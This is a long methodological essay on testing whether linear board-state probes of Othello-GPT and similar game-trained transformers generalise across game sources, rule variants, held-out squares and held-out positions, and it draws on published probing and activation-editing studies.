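A probing experiment uses games to train the network, fit the probe and test the probe. To learn whether the probe transfers, the researcher has to change only the test games. The table shows what each combination of synthetic and championship games measures, where "unfamiliar" means unlike the games used to train the network.

| Probe fitted on | Probe tested on | Network trained on synthetic games | Network trained on championship games |
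|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | Ordinary test | Ordinary test, unfamiliar games |
| Synthetic | Championship | Transfer test | Transfer test |
| Championship | Championship | Ordinary test, unfamiliar games | Ordinary test |
| Championship | Synthetic | Transfer test | Transfer test |

In the ordinary tests, the researcher fits a separate probe to each kind of game, so high scores on both random and expert games do not show that either probe would work on the other kind. If random games contain one cue to a disc's label and expert games contain another, each probe could score well by using the cue in its own games and fail on games without that cue.

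### The championship network

Li and colleagues collected 7,605 championship games from one online archive and 132,921 from another. They trained a second Othello-GPT on 80% of the combined set, or about 112,000 games. The network trained on synthetic games had learned from almost 180 times as many.

| | Synthetic network | Championship network |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal first choices | 0.01% | 5.17% |
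| Best linear probe, error | 20.4% | 23.6% |
| Best nonlinear probe, error | 1.7% | 9.4% |

All of these probes predicted black, white or empty. The nonlinear probe's error on an untrained network was at least 25.4%, so the championship network clearly carries a lot of information about the board, though less than the synthetic one. The linear result is little evidence of whether a linear probe could read mine/yours from the championship network, since a linear probe for colour also does badly on the synthetic network.

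None of these figures measures transfer. Li and colleagues fitted separate probes for each network and split each set of activations at random, so the fitting and validation data came from the same kind of game. Their tables label the results by the network's training games. If they also probed each network on its own kind of game, as seems natural, they changed the network and the probing data together. If they used one kind of game throughout, only the network changed. (Their single set of results for an untrained network fits either reading. A difference in probing games might also explain why their linear colour probe did almost five points better than that of Nanda and colleagues on the same network.)

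The championship network was trained on far less data, and a network that often predicts illegal moves probably represents some squares incorrectly. The gap between 1.7% and 9.4% is therefore not good evidence that probes work poorly on expert play.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) helps to separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its source. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on subsets of Li and colleagues' two datasets and tested each model on held-out games from the same source. With 20,000 training games, all seven made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on synthetic ones. GPT-2 trained from scratch, for example, had an error rate of 17.7% on championship games and 26.8% on synthetic games. Its error rate fell to 5.6% with the full championship set and to 13.6% with 200,000 synthetic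 games. It fell below 0.1% only with the full synthetic set.

With the same number of games, then, championship data did not make legal moves harder to learn. The championship network's 5.17% is most likely due to having too few games. But Yuan and Søgaard's test games also differ between the sources, and expert moves may be easier to predict because players often repeat the same lines. A network could make legal predictions in familiar lines without tracking the board very well.

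Li and colleagues found another difference between their two networks by editing the encoded state of one square at a time and measuring how the predicted move's probability changed. In the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the championship network. This makes sense for a network that predicts what an expert would play, since a good move depends on more of the board than a legal one. The two networks may therefore encode different information alongside the board, so probes for them could rely on different correlates.

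### What other studies trained, fitted and tested

Yuan and Søgaard compared networks directly instead of fitting board-state probes, because they were worried that probes can pick up spurious correlations. They gave two networks the same list of moves, took the activations from the last layer of each, and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. After this mapping the activations were very similar. This shows that different architectures end up with related representations, but networks trained on the same games could also depend on the same regularities. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a particular board label can still be decoded when the games change.

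In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained one 8-layer network on 22,607 human checkers games and another on 16 million random ones. They fitted linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, using half of the probing data, and tested them on the other half. The best probe was right on 86.6% of the 32 playable squares for the human-game network and 87.2% for the random-game network, compared with at most 75.7% for an untrained network of the same size.

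The two scores are almost equal, but they come from different probes on different networks, so they don't show whether either probe would work on the other kind of game. The study does show that a network can have more accurate probes and still make fewer legal moves. The random-game network's probes were slightly more accurate, but it made only around a hundred legal moves over 100 sampled games, while the human-game network made thousands.

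Karvonen trained his chess networks on human games, fitted his probes on 10,000 other human games and tested them on 10,000 more. He had suspected that the championship Othello network gave poor results because its dataset was small, so he used 16 million games, about 120 times as many as in the larger Othello archive. His results show that a network can learn to represent the board accurately from human games, at least in chess. They don't show whether the probes would work on games from a different source, because all three sets of games came from human play.

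Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* describes further networks trained on games by the chess engine Stockfish and on mixtures of engine and human games. The post reports only one accuracy for the board probe, which classified 99.2% of squares correctly over 10,000 games. It gives no result for a probe fitted on games from one source and tested on games from the other. Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on random, human and engine games, but they fitted each finished network's probe on 50,000 games from that network's training set.

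None of these studies reports how accurately a board-state probe fitted on human games decodes random games, or the reverse. The closest result is from Karvonen, who applied a probe for player skill, rather than board state, to chess games that began with random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

### A cross-source experiment for Othello

The missing experiment would be cheap, because Li and colleagues have released the synthetic network and they describe where the championship games came from. Their 20% validation set holds about 28,000 championship games that neither network saw in training. A researcher could proceed as follows:

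1. Keep the synthetic network fixed. Fit a linear probe for each candidate target on synthetic games, and use further synthetic games to choose the layer and the target.
2. Freeze the chosen probe and test it on new synthetic games and on championship games.
3. Fit another probe for the same target and layer on an equal number of championship games, and test it on the same championship test games.
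4. Repeat everything with the championship network.

The second step gives the transfer score, and the third gives a fair baseline for it. The transferred and refitted probes read the same activations from the same positions, so any difference between their scores must come from the games they were fitted on. A drop in score from synthetic to championship games in the second step is harder to interpret, because the network itself may track the board less well in unfamiliar positions.

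Splitting by game is less effective for championship games than for synthetic ones. Experts repeat openings, so a test game may share its first ten or fifteen moves with games in the fitting set. The researcher should leave out test positions that also occur in the fitting games, or at least report them separately.

The simple features should be tested on the same change of source as the probe. Garg's classifier, which used placement features, was about 80% accurate on held-out random games, but he fitted and tested it only on random games. A researcher could fit the same classifier on synthetic games and test it on championship games. If its accuracy fell sharply while the probe's held steady, the probe could not be relying on placement in the way the classifier does. If both held steady, placement would still be a useful cue in the championship games, and the probe's success would be weaker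 evidence.

Sampling error should not be a problem, because 1,000 test games give a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points if accuracy varies between games as much as in Garg's results.

### What changes when experts play

Every championship game is a sequence of legal moves, so random play could in principle produce it, but expert play changes how often each kind of position occurs.

Random and expert games differ from the second move. After Black opens at C4, White can reply at C3, E3 or C5. Each reply occurs a third of the time in random games, but experts almost never choose C5. Because experts concentrate on a few openings, the colour of a central square early in their games may be easier to guess from the move number alone.

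In the middle of the game, experts try to keep many legal moves for themselves and leave few for the opponent, a strategy players call mobility. Flipping many discs tends to give the opponent more places to play, so strong players often prefer moves that flip only a few. A player who is winning may therefore have fewer discs than the opponent until late in the game. If discs flip less often, the player who placed a disc is a better guide to its present colour, which raises the placement floor.

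Squares near the corners also differ between expert and random games. A disc in a corner can never flip, and it protects discs of the same colour next to it along the edge. Experts therefore avoid the square diagonally next to an empty corner, because a move there often lets the opponent take the corner. In expert games, these squares probably fill later than in random games, and edges probably hold longer runs of a single colour. A probe for an edge square that relied on the state of neighbouring squares could therefore do better on expert games than on random ones.

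Testing on games from a different source can expose a target that fits random play only because of such tendencies. Suppose a search produced a target that labels each disc by whether its colour has the majority on the board. In random games the player who has just moved tends to hold the majority, so this label often coincides with "yours". To use invented figures, suppose the two labels agree on 70% of discs in random games and 55% in championship games. A probe that reads mine/yours perfectly would match the majority label at those same rates, while its accuracy on mine/yours stayed at 100%.

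Games from a different source do not help distinguish every pair of targets. Any two of the 2⁵⁹ targets that swap colours by move number, such as black/white and the timestep version of mine/yours, disagree at the same move numbers in random and championship games, so the researcher still has to separate turns or score each move number. A new source helps distinguish the timestep and player-to-move definitions of "mine" only if it contains more games in which a player passes.

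### One list of moves, two boards

In human and random games alike, a given list of moves always leads to the same board. Under different rules, it can lead to different ones. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a game by its starting position, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for updating the board after each move. They call ordinary Othello "Classic" and compare it with three variants:

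- NoMidFlip has the same start and the same rule for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped row. If Black traps three white discs, all three turn black in Classic, while in NoMidFlip the middle one stays white.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out. A player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Squares can become empty again, so knowing where somebody has played is no longer enough to know which squares are full.
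- Iago has the rules of Classic but a scrambled vocabulary, so the token that stands for one square in Classic stands for another square in Iago.

NoMidFlip is especially useful for studying artifacts because many lists of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. A network's activations depend only on the list, so they are the same for both boards. The move number, the last few moves and the player who placed each disc are also the same. On a square where the two boards differ, any single probe can be right about at most one of them.

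Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT, some on 20 million random games of one variant and others on 40 million split equally between two. Their vocabulary includes a token for passing, so the timestep always determines whose turn it is. For each variant, they fitted linear mine/yours/empty probes on 100,000 lists of moves, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. The probes were accurate for every variant, but less so in early layers and in networks trained on two variants.

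That is some evidence that the mine/yours target isn't specific to ordinary Othello. However, in all the variants the players still alternate and the rules treat both players alike, so a target that depended on alternation would work in every variant too.

### How similar are the probes?

For each network trained on Classic and one variant, Chawla and colleagues fitted one probe per game and compared the two probes' directions for the same label on the same square. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each layer, they then looked for the single rotation of the 512-dimensional activation space that best aligns the Classic directions with the variant's across all squares and labels.

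| Classic compared with | Similarity | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | at most about 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The random directions score as high as 0.68 after rotation because a probe has only 192 directions, three for each square, and a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to align them. This makes 0.68 the baseline for the rotated scores. With that baseline set to 0 and perfect alignment to 1, Iago scores 0.94 and DelFlank about 0.7 or more.

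The Classic and Iago directions are almost perpendicular before rotation, so a Classic probe applied directly to Iago games would detect almost nothing, despite the high similarity after rotation. That similarity shows that the network arranges its information about the squares in the same pattern for both games, but in a different part of the activation space.

Chawla and colleagues confirmed this pattern for Iago with held-out data. They estimated a single rotation from matching pairs of Classic and Iago activations, applied it to activations from new Classic games at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whichever of the first seven layers they chose. This is stronger evidence than the similarity of the probes because it shows that the rotation works on new games and that the network can use the rotated activations.

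*mOthello* (2024) describes a more direct test for networks that learn the same game in several vocabularies. The researchers fit a probe on games written in one vocabulary, with labels from an Othello simulator, then apply it to games written in another. They change neither the network nor the probe, so this is a true transfer test. According to Chawla and colleagues, *mOthello* found that the representations line up only when the vocabularies share some tokens.

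### Using one game's probe on another game

To see whether the network uses the directions in the same way, Chawla and colleagues added a probe's direction to its activations at all eight layers. Each edit was meant to change a disc from "mine" to "yours", or the reverse, or to erase it. They then counted the errors in the network's top predictions, judged against the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Probes from the wrong game worked nearly as well as probes from the right one, even between Classic and DelFlank.

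This shows that the directions overlap in their effects, but an edit can succeed with a less accurate direction than a probe needs. If two directions of equal length have a similarity of 0.67, a push along one still moves the activations two thirds as far along the other. A strong enough push can then have the right effect, as long as the part that doesn't match the other direction does little harm. When the same direction is used as a probe, that part can pick up unrelated activity and cause errors. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing all layers at once may be stronger than necessary, and they do not report how accurately a Classic probe labels the squares in DelFlank games.

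They report one result in which only the test games changed. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, they expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic after five moves and about 19 after ten, so longer move lists that are legal in both games are almost absent from the network's DelFlank training data. DelFlank probes from layer 5, which were accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, got only about 67% of squares right on these lists. Classic probes got about 99% right on the same lists when scored against the Classic board.

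The network seems to treat these lists as Classic games and to stop tracking the DelFlank board. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the activations in layer 2 towards DelFlank, the layer-5 DelFlank probe's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. They had not changed the probe, so at least part of its poor performance came from what the network computed.

With Classic and NoMidFlip, where shared lists are common, the network keeps information about both boards. The NoMidFlip probes can recover squares where the boards differ, although less accurately as the game goes on. The two probes' directions for a square also differ more when its state is more likely to differ between the games. This relation explains 95% of the variation between squares in the last layer. The feed-forward network in layer 4 adds a strong signal on squares where the boards differ and almost none elsewhere. The directions for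 "empty" are nearly identical because discs never leave the board in either game.

### What a single-game network would add

These comparisons use networks trained on both games. Such a network would be expected to represent both boards and share directions between them, since it has to predict moves in both. The results do not show how a Classic probe would perform in a network that was never trained on the other rules. Chawla and colleagues also trained each network only once and always mixed the two games equally.

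A network trained only on Classic would allow a sharper test of a searched target. Its training does not require it to compute the NoMidFlip board, even though the moves determine that board just as fully as the Classic one. A researcher could run the network on move lists that are legal in both games, fit one probe to the Classic labels and another to the NoMidFlip labels, and score both on held-out games using only the squares where the boards disagree. If the NoMidFlip labels were as easy to read as the Classic ones, high accuracy would be little evidence of which board the network represents. If only the Classic labels were readable, the moves alone could not explain the difference, unless the Classic labels were also easier to predict from simple features. The researcher should therefore measure the floor for both sets of labels on these squares.

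The same squares can show whether a probe fitted to Classic labels fails to track flips. When a trapped row of three discs flips for the first time, the middle disc changes colour in Classic but keeps its original colour in NoMidFlip. A probe that relied on who placed the disc would therefore match the NoMidFlip board on the middle square.

The researcher should end each list of moves before the first one that is illegal in either game. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can separate legal from illegal moves and can distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and moving out of turn. An illegal move therefore changes the activations in ways that a legal move does not, and a probe might fail after one even if it had decoded the board correctly up to that point.

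## Holding out squares and regions of the board

A researcher who changes the games or the rules still fits and tests the probe on every square of the board. If a target suits some squares much better than others, an average over all 64 would hide the difference. Holding out squares would show it, but a standard probe has separate weights for each square, so it can't make predictions for squares left out of training.

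*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) describes its probe as a single linear map from 512 activations to 64 × 3 scores, but each square has its own rows in that map. Karvonen's chess probes also have separate rows for each square. Perhaps for this reason, no published study of a board game appears to have held out squares.

A researcher can avoid the problem in two ways. The first is to hold squares out of the selection, by choosing the target on some squares and then fitting new probes for it on the rest. The second is to hold squares out of the fitting, by using a probe that computes each square's weights from a rule shared by the whole board.

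### Choosing the target on some squares

Fitting fresh probes on held-out squares tests whether a target's advantage extends beyond the squares used to choose it. Each held-out square gets its own weights, so only the target has to carry over. The researcher should also fit probes for the rejected targets on these squares, to see whether the chosen target still scores higher. The final scores should come from new games.

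The target has to be a rule that applies to any square, such as mine/yours/empty. A search that chose between black/white and mine/yours separately for each square would produce a list of 64 choices, with no label for a square outside the search.

Such a search would also overfit more. Suppose two targets are equally good, their errors are independent, and a probe's accuracy on one square varies between games with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented figure). Over 200 games, the standard error is 25/√200, or 1.8 points. The larger of two draws from a standard normal distribution is 0.56 on average, so choosing the better target for one square inflates its score by

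0.56 × 1.8 = 1.0 point.

Every square gets a similar boost, so averaging over the board doesn't remove it. With the standard error of 0.35 points from the earlier example, choosing one target for the whole board would inflate the score by only 0.2 points.

Holding squares out of the selection cannot expose a regularity that applies across the whole board. The targets that swap colours by move number use the same rule on every square, so their ranking should be about the same on any group of squares.

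### Probes with shared weights

To predict the state of a square outside the fitting data, a probe needs to compute its weights from something known about the square, such as its row and column. The nearest published design is in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Its probe gives label *c* on square *s* the score

*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀,

where *r*ₛ is a vector for the square, *f*꜀ is a vector for the label, and *B* is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations by a linear map shared by all squares. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, the probe has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for a standard linear probe, and still reaches 99% accuracy.

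This probe can't predict the state of an unseen square either, because there would be no data to fit *r*ₛ. However, a researcher could fit the shared parts on the other squares, freeze them, and then fit only the 52 numbers for the new square instead of the usual 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights. Success would show that the network stores the new square's state along directions it also uses for the other squares.

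A second version of the probe replaces *r*ₛ with one vector for the square's row and another for its column. This probe could learn about row 3 and column D without seeing D3, but in the version used for interventions, data from the other 63 squares would not determine the weights for D3. Each vector in that version has eight numbers, so the eight row vectors can be completely independent, and so can the eight column vectors. The shared map has 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 weights, enough to give every square its own weights for telling three labels apart.

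Cutting the row vectors to seven numbers would fix this. Eight vectors of length seven must satisfy some linear relation, which the probe can learn from the other columns. That relation could then determine the weights for D3 from those for the other seven squares in column D.

Failure on the held-out squares would be hard to interpret. A network could store every square's state accurately but along unrelated directions. Then no shared rule would predict the directions for a new square, even with the right target. Success would be much more informative, because the researcher would have read a square's state without using any of its labels.

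### A rule for the "empty" direction

There is already a candidate rule for the label "empty". When a player plays on a square, attention heads in the first layer copy information about that move to later positions in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues calculated what each head would write for each move from the network's weights alone, multiplying the move's vector by the two matrices that determine the head's output. They then compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square.

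The two should point in opposite directions, because a square with a move on it isn't empty. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. (The published formula takes the maximum over the heads, which presumably means the head with the strongest negative similarity.)

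Nanda and colleagues had fitted the probe on all the squares, so their comparison explains its weights but doesn't test the rule on new ones. A researcher could do this as follows:

1. Divide the 60 playable squares into a fitting group and a held-out group.
2. On the fitting group, choose how much weight to give each of the eight heads and where to put the threshold between empty and full. This takes only nine numbers.
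3. For each held-out square, calculate what the heads would write for a move there. Combine their outputs with the same weights, apply the same threshold, and score the predictions on new games.
4. Fit an ordinary probe for "empty" on the held-out squares as a comparison.

The held-out score can be compared with the existing probe's accuracy at classifying squares as empty or full, which was 76.8% before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% after them. Before the heads, the activations contain no information about earlier moves beyond what the latest move and its number imply. A held-out score near 98.9% would show that the rule works, while one near 76.8% would give little reason to think the rule had found the record of past moves.

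The researcher should report results separately for squares played by each side. Heads 4 and 7 attend only to the current player's moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 only to the opponent's. A rule that relied on head 4 could therefore miss every square the opponent had filled.

Even a probe that perfectly separated empty squares from full ones would not help choose between black/white and mine/yours, which agree on every empty square. Nor would it show that the network computes flips, because, as Li and colleagues point out, whether a square is full is a linear function of the moves. To test a target on unseen squares, the researcher would need a similar rule for the direction that separates "mine" from "yours". The first layer's heads could supply a direction for who placed a disc, but who owns the disc now also depends on every later flip.

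### The grid in the probe weights

The network might also arrange its directions according to the layout of the board, and a held-out square's probe weights could then be predicted partly from those of its neighbours. To look for such an arrangement, Li and colleagues plotted each square's probe weights as a point in a few dimensions and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The lines formed a distorted version of the board's grid, but probes on an untrained network also produced a grid, though a more jumbled one.

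*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* measures this effect with the 52-number square vectors. For each pair of squares, the researchers calculated the similarity of the two vectors and predicted it from the number of rows and columns between the squares. They compared Othello-GPT with two baselines:

| Data used to train the probe | Variance explained by distance on the board |
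|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 54% |
| Real boards, with a random vector for each square and label | 24% |
| Boards with the state of each square chosen independently | 3% |

The prediction for each pair is the average over all pairs with the same row and column gaps. There are 63 combinations of gaps and 2,016 pairs, so fitting these averages to unrelated numbers would explain about 3% (62/2,015) of the variance. The last baseline therefore shows essentially no grid structure.

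The middle baseline has no network, and its random vectors contain no information about which squares are neighbours. The grid must therefore come from the boards, where the states of nearby squares are correlated. Othello-GPT's activations add a good deal to this grid structure, and about 60% of the nearest neighbours among its square vectors are also neighbours on the board. But distance leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, so weights predicted from a square's location alone may be rather inaccurate.

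The correlation between neighbouring squares could also let a shared-weight probe do fairly well on the held-out square D3 by reading C3 and E3 instead, whose states it had learned to decode. The researcher should therefore measure how well the true labels of the neighbouring squares predict the held-out one, and require the probe to do better. It would also help to score separately the discs whose owner differs from that of most neighbouring discs.

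One published result seems to suggest that neighbouring squares are of no use, but it doesn't make a check for them unnecessary. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the researchers removed the directions that a square's probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and got 33% accuracy. They regard this as chance level and conclude that the board representation is unique. But always answering "empty" would score about 47% on average, and the removal left most of the information about neighbouring squares in place. The low figure may reflect how they trained or scored the second probe.

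### Corners, edges and the centre

A random sample of squares would mix squares with very different behaviour. A disc can flip only if it lies between two others in a straight line. A corner is at the end of every line through it, so a corner disc never flips. Discs elsewhere on an edge can flip only along that edge, while those inside the board can flip along a row, a column or either diagonal.

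| Squares | Number | Lines along which a disc can flip | Symmetry classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Other edge squares | 24 | 1 | 6 |
| Inside, except the centre | 32 | 4 | 10 |
| Centre | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a search proposes to label each disc by whether the player to move placed it. In a corner this always agrees with mine/yours, so the two targets have identical labels and no amount of corner data could separate them. Elsewhere the proposed label is wrong whenever a disc has flipped an odd number of times. Over the whole board, Garg's classifier with placement features was right about only 64% to 65% of discs. Choosing the target on corners and edges and testing it on inside squares is therefore a good way to catch a target that ignores flips. (A change of rules is just as uneven: where Chawla and colleagues changed only which trapped discs flip, the corners were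 unaffected.)

Corners separate black/white labels from mine/yours labels, because a corner disc never changes colour but its mine/yours label changes with the player to move. Corners are empty for much of the game, so the researcher should score the probe only on corners that hold a disc.

The four centre squares are full from the start, so they have no label for who placed the disc. This makes them useful for testing whether a target's advantage extends to squares where placement is no help. They are poor for testing shared weights, though, because they have no move token from which to calculate a direction, and the other squares, on which the probe is fitted, all start empty.

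### Equivalent squares

Some squares are nearly equivalent because of the board's symmetry. A square board has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that leaves every square in place, and four reflections. Only four of these preserve Othello's starting position. They are the rotation that leaves every square in place, the half-turn, and the reflections in the two long diagonals. The other four swap the black and white starting discs.

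Squares that these four symmetries map onto each other form a class. Each reflection leaves the eight squares on its diagonal in place, and the half turn leaves none, so the number of classes is

(64 + 0 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 20.

Twelve classes have four squares each, and eight have two. Black's four possible first moves in the sample game (C4, D3, E6 and F5) make up one class.

In random games, the squares in a symmetry class have the same statistics. For example, C4 is as likely as D3 to be empty, black or white at any given move number. Holding out only D3 is a weak test, because a target chosen on C4, E6 and F5 that happens to fit their statistics will also fit D3. Holding out the whole class is a stronger test, because the researcher then chooses the target without using any square that has the same statistics. In championship games the symmetry may be less exact, since players may prefer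 one of the four equivalent openings.

However, the members of a class lie in different parts of the board, so their neighbours stay in the fitting data. Holding out a single quarter of the board removes many neighbours but leaves equivalent squares in the opposite quarter. A researcher can deal with both problems by holding out two diagonally opposite quarters together, such as A1–D4 and E5–H8. These contain ten complete classes and exactly half of each kind of square in the table. Only squares along the border between the held-out half and the other half still have neighbours in the fitting data. The researcher can then swap the two halves and repeat the test.

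The two halves still have a lot in common. A quarter turn maps one onto the other with the starting colours exchanged, so a pattern that doesn't depend on those colours, such as edges filling late, will appear in both. Exposing that edge pattern requires a split between edge and inside squares.

### Held-out regions on a map

The closest published test uses maps instead of boards. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through Llama-2 language models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They worried that a model might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then put each place at the centre of its country, and the map would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

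To test this, they held out one country, US state or New York City borough at a time and fitted the probe on the rest. If the model represented only separate facts about country membership, the probe would have no basis for placing an unseen country.

For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would score 0.5. The table compares the average error with the region included in the fitting data and with the region held out. The last column gives the share of the advantage over random that remained after holding the region out.

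| Region and model | Included | Held out | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 70 billion parameters | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| Countries, 7 billion | 0.071 | 0.170 | 77% |
| US states, 70 billion | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
| US states, 7 billion | 0.144 | 0.192 | 87% |
| New York boroughs, 70 billion | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |
| New York boroughs, 7 billion | 0.331 | 0.473 | 16% |

The probes clearly generalised to held-out countries and states, but hardly to held-out boroughs. For countries and states, they tended to put the held-out region in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the models represent location and that the probes memorise how to convert that representation into human coordinates. They note that the models could be using simpler features that cross borders, such as membership of a larger region.

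Garg's reanalysis agrees with the result for New York. Spelling alone explained 33% of the variance in location, with a 95% interval of 29% to 37%, so even the largest model's probe did not clearly beat it. For the world, spelling explained 61% and the probes explained 88% to 91%. For the United States, spelling explained 46% and the probes explained 80% to 86%. The probes that clearly beat spelling were the same ones that carried over to held-out regions.

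However, Garg did not run the spelling classifier on held-out regions. Spelling might help there too, because a probe that had learned where other Spanish-speaking countries are could use Spanish names to place an unseen one. So the 77% to 87% of the advantage that remained for countries and states may not all be evidence of a map inside the model.

The comparison with board games is imperfect because the map probe uses the same weights for every place, so it can make a prediction for any place. A board probe can do this only if its squares share weights. But Gurnee and Tegmark's worry also applies to ordinary board probes, because the researcher supplies the layout of the board by deciding which set of weights belongs to which square. Given their finding about direction and distance, a shared-weight probe might find the right direction for a held-out square but put the threshold between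 "mine" and "yours" in the wrong place. The researcher should therefore check whether discs labelled "mine" get higher scores than discs labelled "yours", as well as how many labels the probe gets right.

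## Holding out positions and piece configurations

A researcher can also hold out particular positions while keeping every square in the fitting data. A test position can be new because its list of moves is new, because no fitting game reached that board, or because the board combines discs in a way that never occurs in the fitting data. Splitting by game guarantees only that whole games are new, so test games may still contain boards that also appear in the fitting data.

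### Different games, same board

The sample game begins with Black at C4 and White at C3. Suppose Black plays D3 next. Black could also make these two moves in the opposite order, starting at D3 and playing C4 after White replies at C3. Both orders lead to the same board, with white discs on C3 and E5, black discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4, and White to move.

When two move lists reach the same position in different orders, a split by game can put one in the fitting data and the other in the test data. The network's activations differ between the two, but the probe has already been trained on the correct label for every square.

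Studies of chess face the same problem. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) removed duplicate games and tested their networks on 1,000 partial games of 51 to 100 moves, none of which occurred in the training data. This guarantees new sequences but not new boards. Chess boards can even recur within one game because pieces can move back, whereas Othello boards can't because every move adds a disc. The researchers gave the network a partial game and the square of a piece that could move, then checked whether the predicted destination was legal. This test uses no trained probe, so it avoids choosing a probe target, but it detects only information about the board that affects the predicted move.

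### Grouping test data by board

To hold out boards as well as games, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Split the games into fitting, selection and test sets as usual.
2. Use a simulator to find the board after every move, and write it as a string of 64 symbols for black, white and empty.
3. Group all positions that have the same string, whichever set they come from.
4. Drop the test positions in any group that also contains a fitting or selection position.

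The string leaves out the player to move. If the same board occurs in the fitting data with the other player to move, the probe has still been fitted to that board's black/white labels.

Dropping positions works better than moving whole games between the sets. Every game has one of four boards after its first move, so if all copies of a board and all positions of a game had to stay together, all games with the same first move would form one group. Because of the example above, the games that open at C4 would also have to stay with those that open at D3. By symmetry, the other two openings would merge as well, leaving at most two groups to divide between the sets.

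In random games, this procedure mainly removes the opening. There are about 390,000 legal sequences of eight moves. Nanda and colleagues fitted their probe on 3.5 million games, or about nine per sequence, so most of their test positions up to move 8 had probably occurred in the fitting data. Those are only 8 of the 59 positions in a game, and repeated boards soon become very rare. Repeats matter more in championship games and for probes flexible enough to memorise boards.

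Grouping by board is an easy precaution but not a demanding test, because two boards that differ by one disc count as different. A test board can be absent from the fitting data even when those data contain many near copies of it.

### A network that never saw one opening

Li and colleagues trained a copy of Othello-GPT without games that opened with C5. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary network. They list four possible openings, C5, D6, E3 and F4, which are the mirror image of those in the official rules. If the 0.02% is an average over all four, and the copy matched the ordinary network on the three it had seen, its error rate after C5 was about 0.05%.

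Li and colleagues note in a footnote that the network's test games may contain boards that also appear in its training games. This did not matter for their purpose, because the network receives only moves and so could memorise only moves.

This result is evidence about the network, not about the probe's target. The researchers counted illegal moves, which requires no probe and no labels for the discs, so the error rate would be 0.02% whether the target they later chose was black/white, mine/yours or one found by a search.

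To test a target, a researcher could use the ordinary network, fit a probe on games with three of the openings, and score it on games with the fourth. This would show whether the probe relies on something specific to the familiar openings, such as which central squares fill first. The test would be weak later in the game, when boards from different openings resemble each other. Using the retrained network would make the result harder to interpret, because the opening would be new to both the network and the probe.

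### Boards that no game can reach

A probe needs activations, and the network produces activations only for a list of moves, so held-out data can't include a board that no legal game reaches. Li and colleagues reached such boards by editing activations. They gave the network a partial game, chose one square and a new state for it, and changed the activation vector *x* of the latest move in small steps:

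*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board.

They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If there were *N* such moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The table shows the average number of errors over 1,000 cases of each kind.

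| | Boards reachable by legal play | Unreachable boards |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| With the edit | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Since both lists contain *N* moves, each illegal move included leaves out a legal one, so any case with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of the reachable cases had any error, and the limit for unreachable boards is 3%.

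These edits show that the network's predictions depend on the information the probe found, which decoding accuracy alone can't show. They also show that the later layers can find legal moves on boards that never occurred in training, so the network can't simply have stored a set of moves for each board. However, each edit changed only one square, so most of the board still came from a legal game.

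The edits worked with both black/white and mine/yours probes, so their success doesn't show which target is right. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse.

Baldwin made more extreme edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, after training a network with the same architecture on 5 million random games and fitting linear mine/yours probes that were over 97% accurate in the last four layers. Adding a probe's direction in a single layer could fill an empty square and give nearly ideal move predictions. No training game contains a position like this, because every disc outside the centre is on a square where someone has played.

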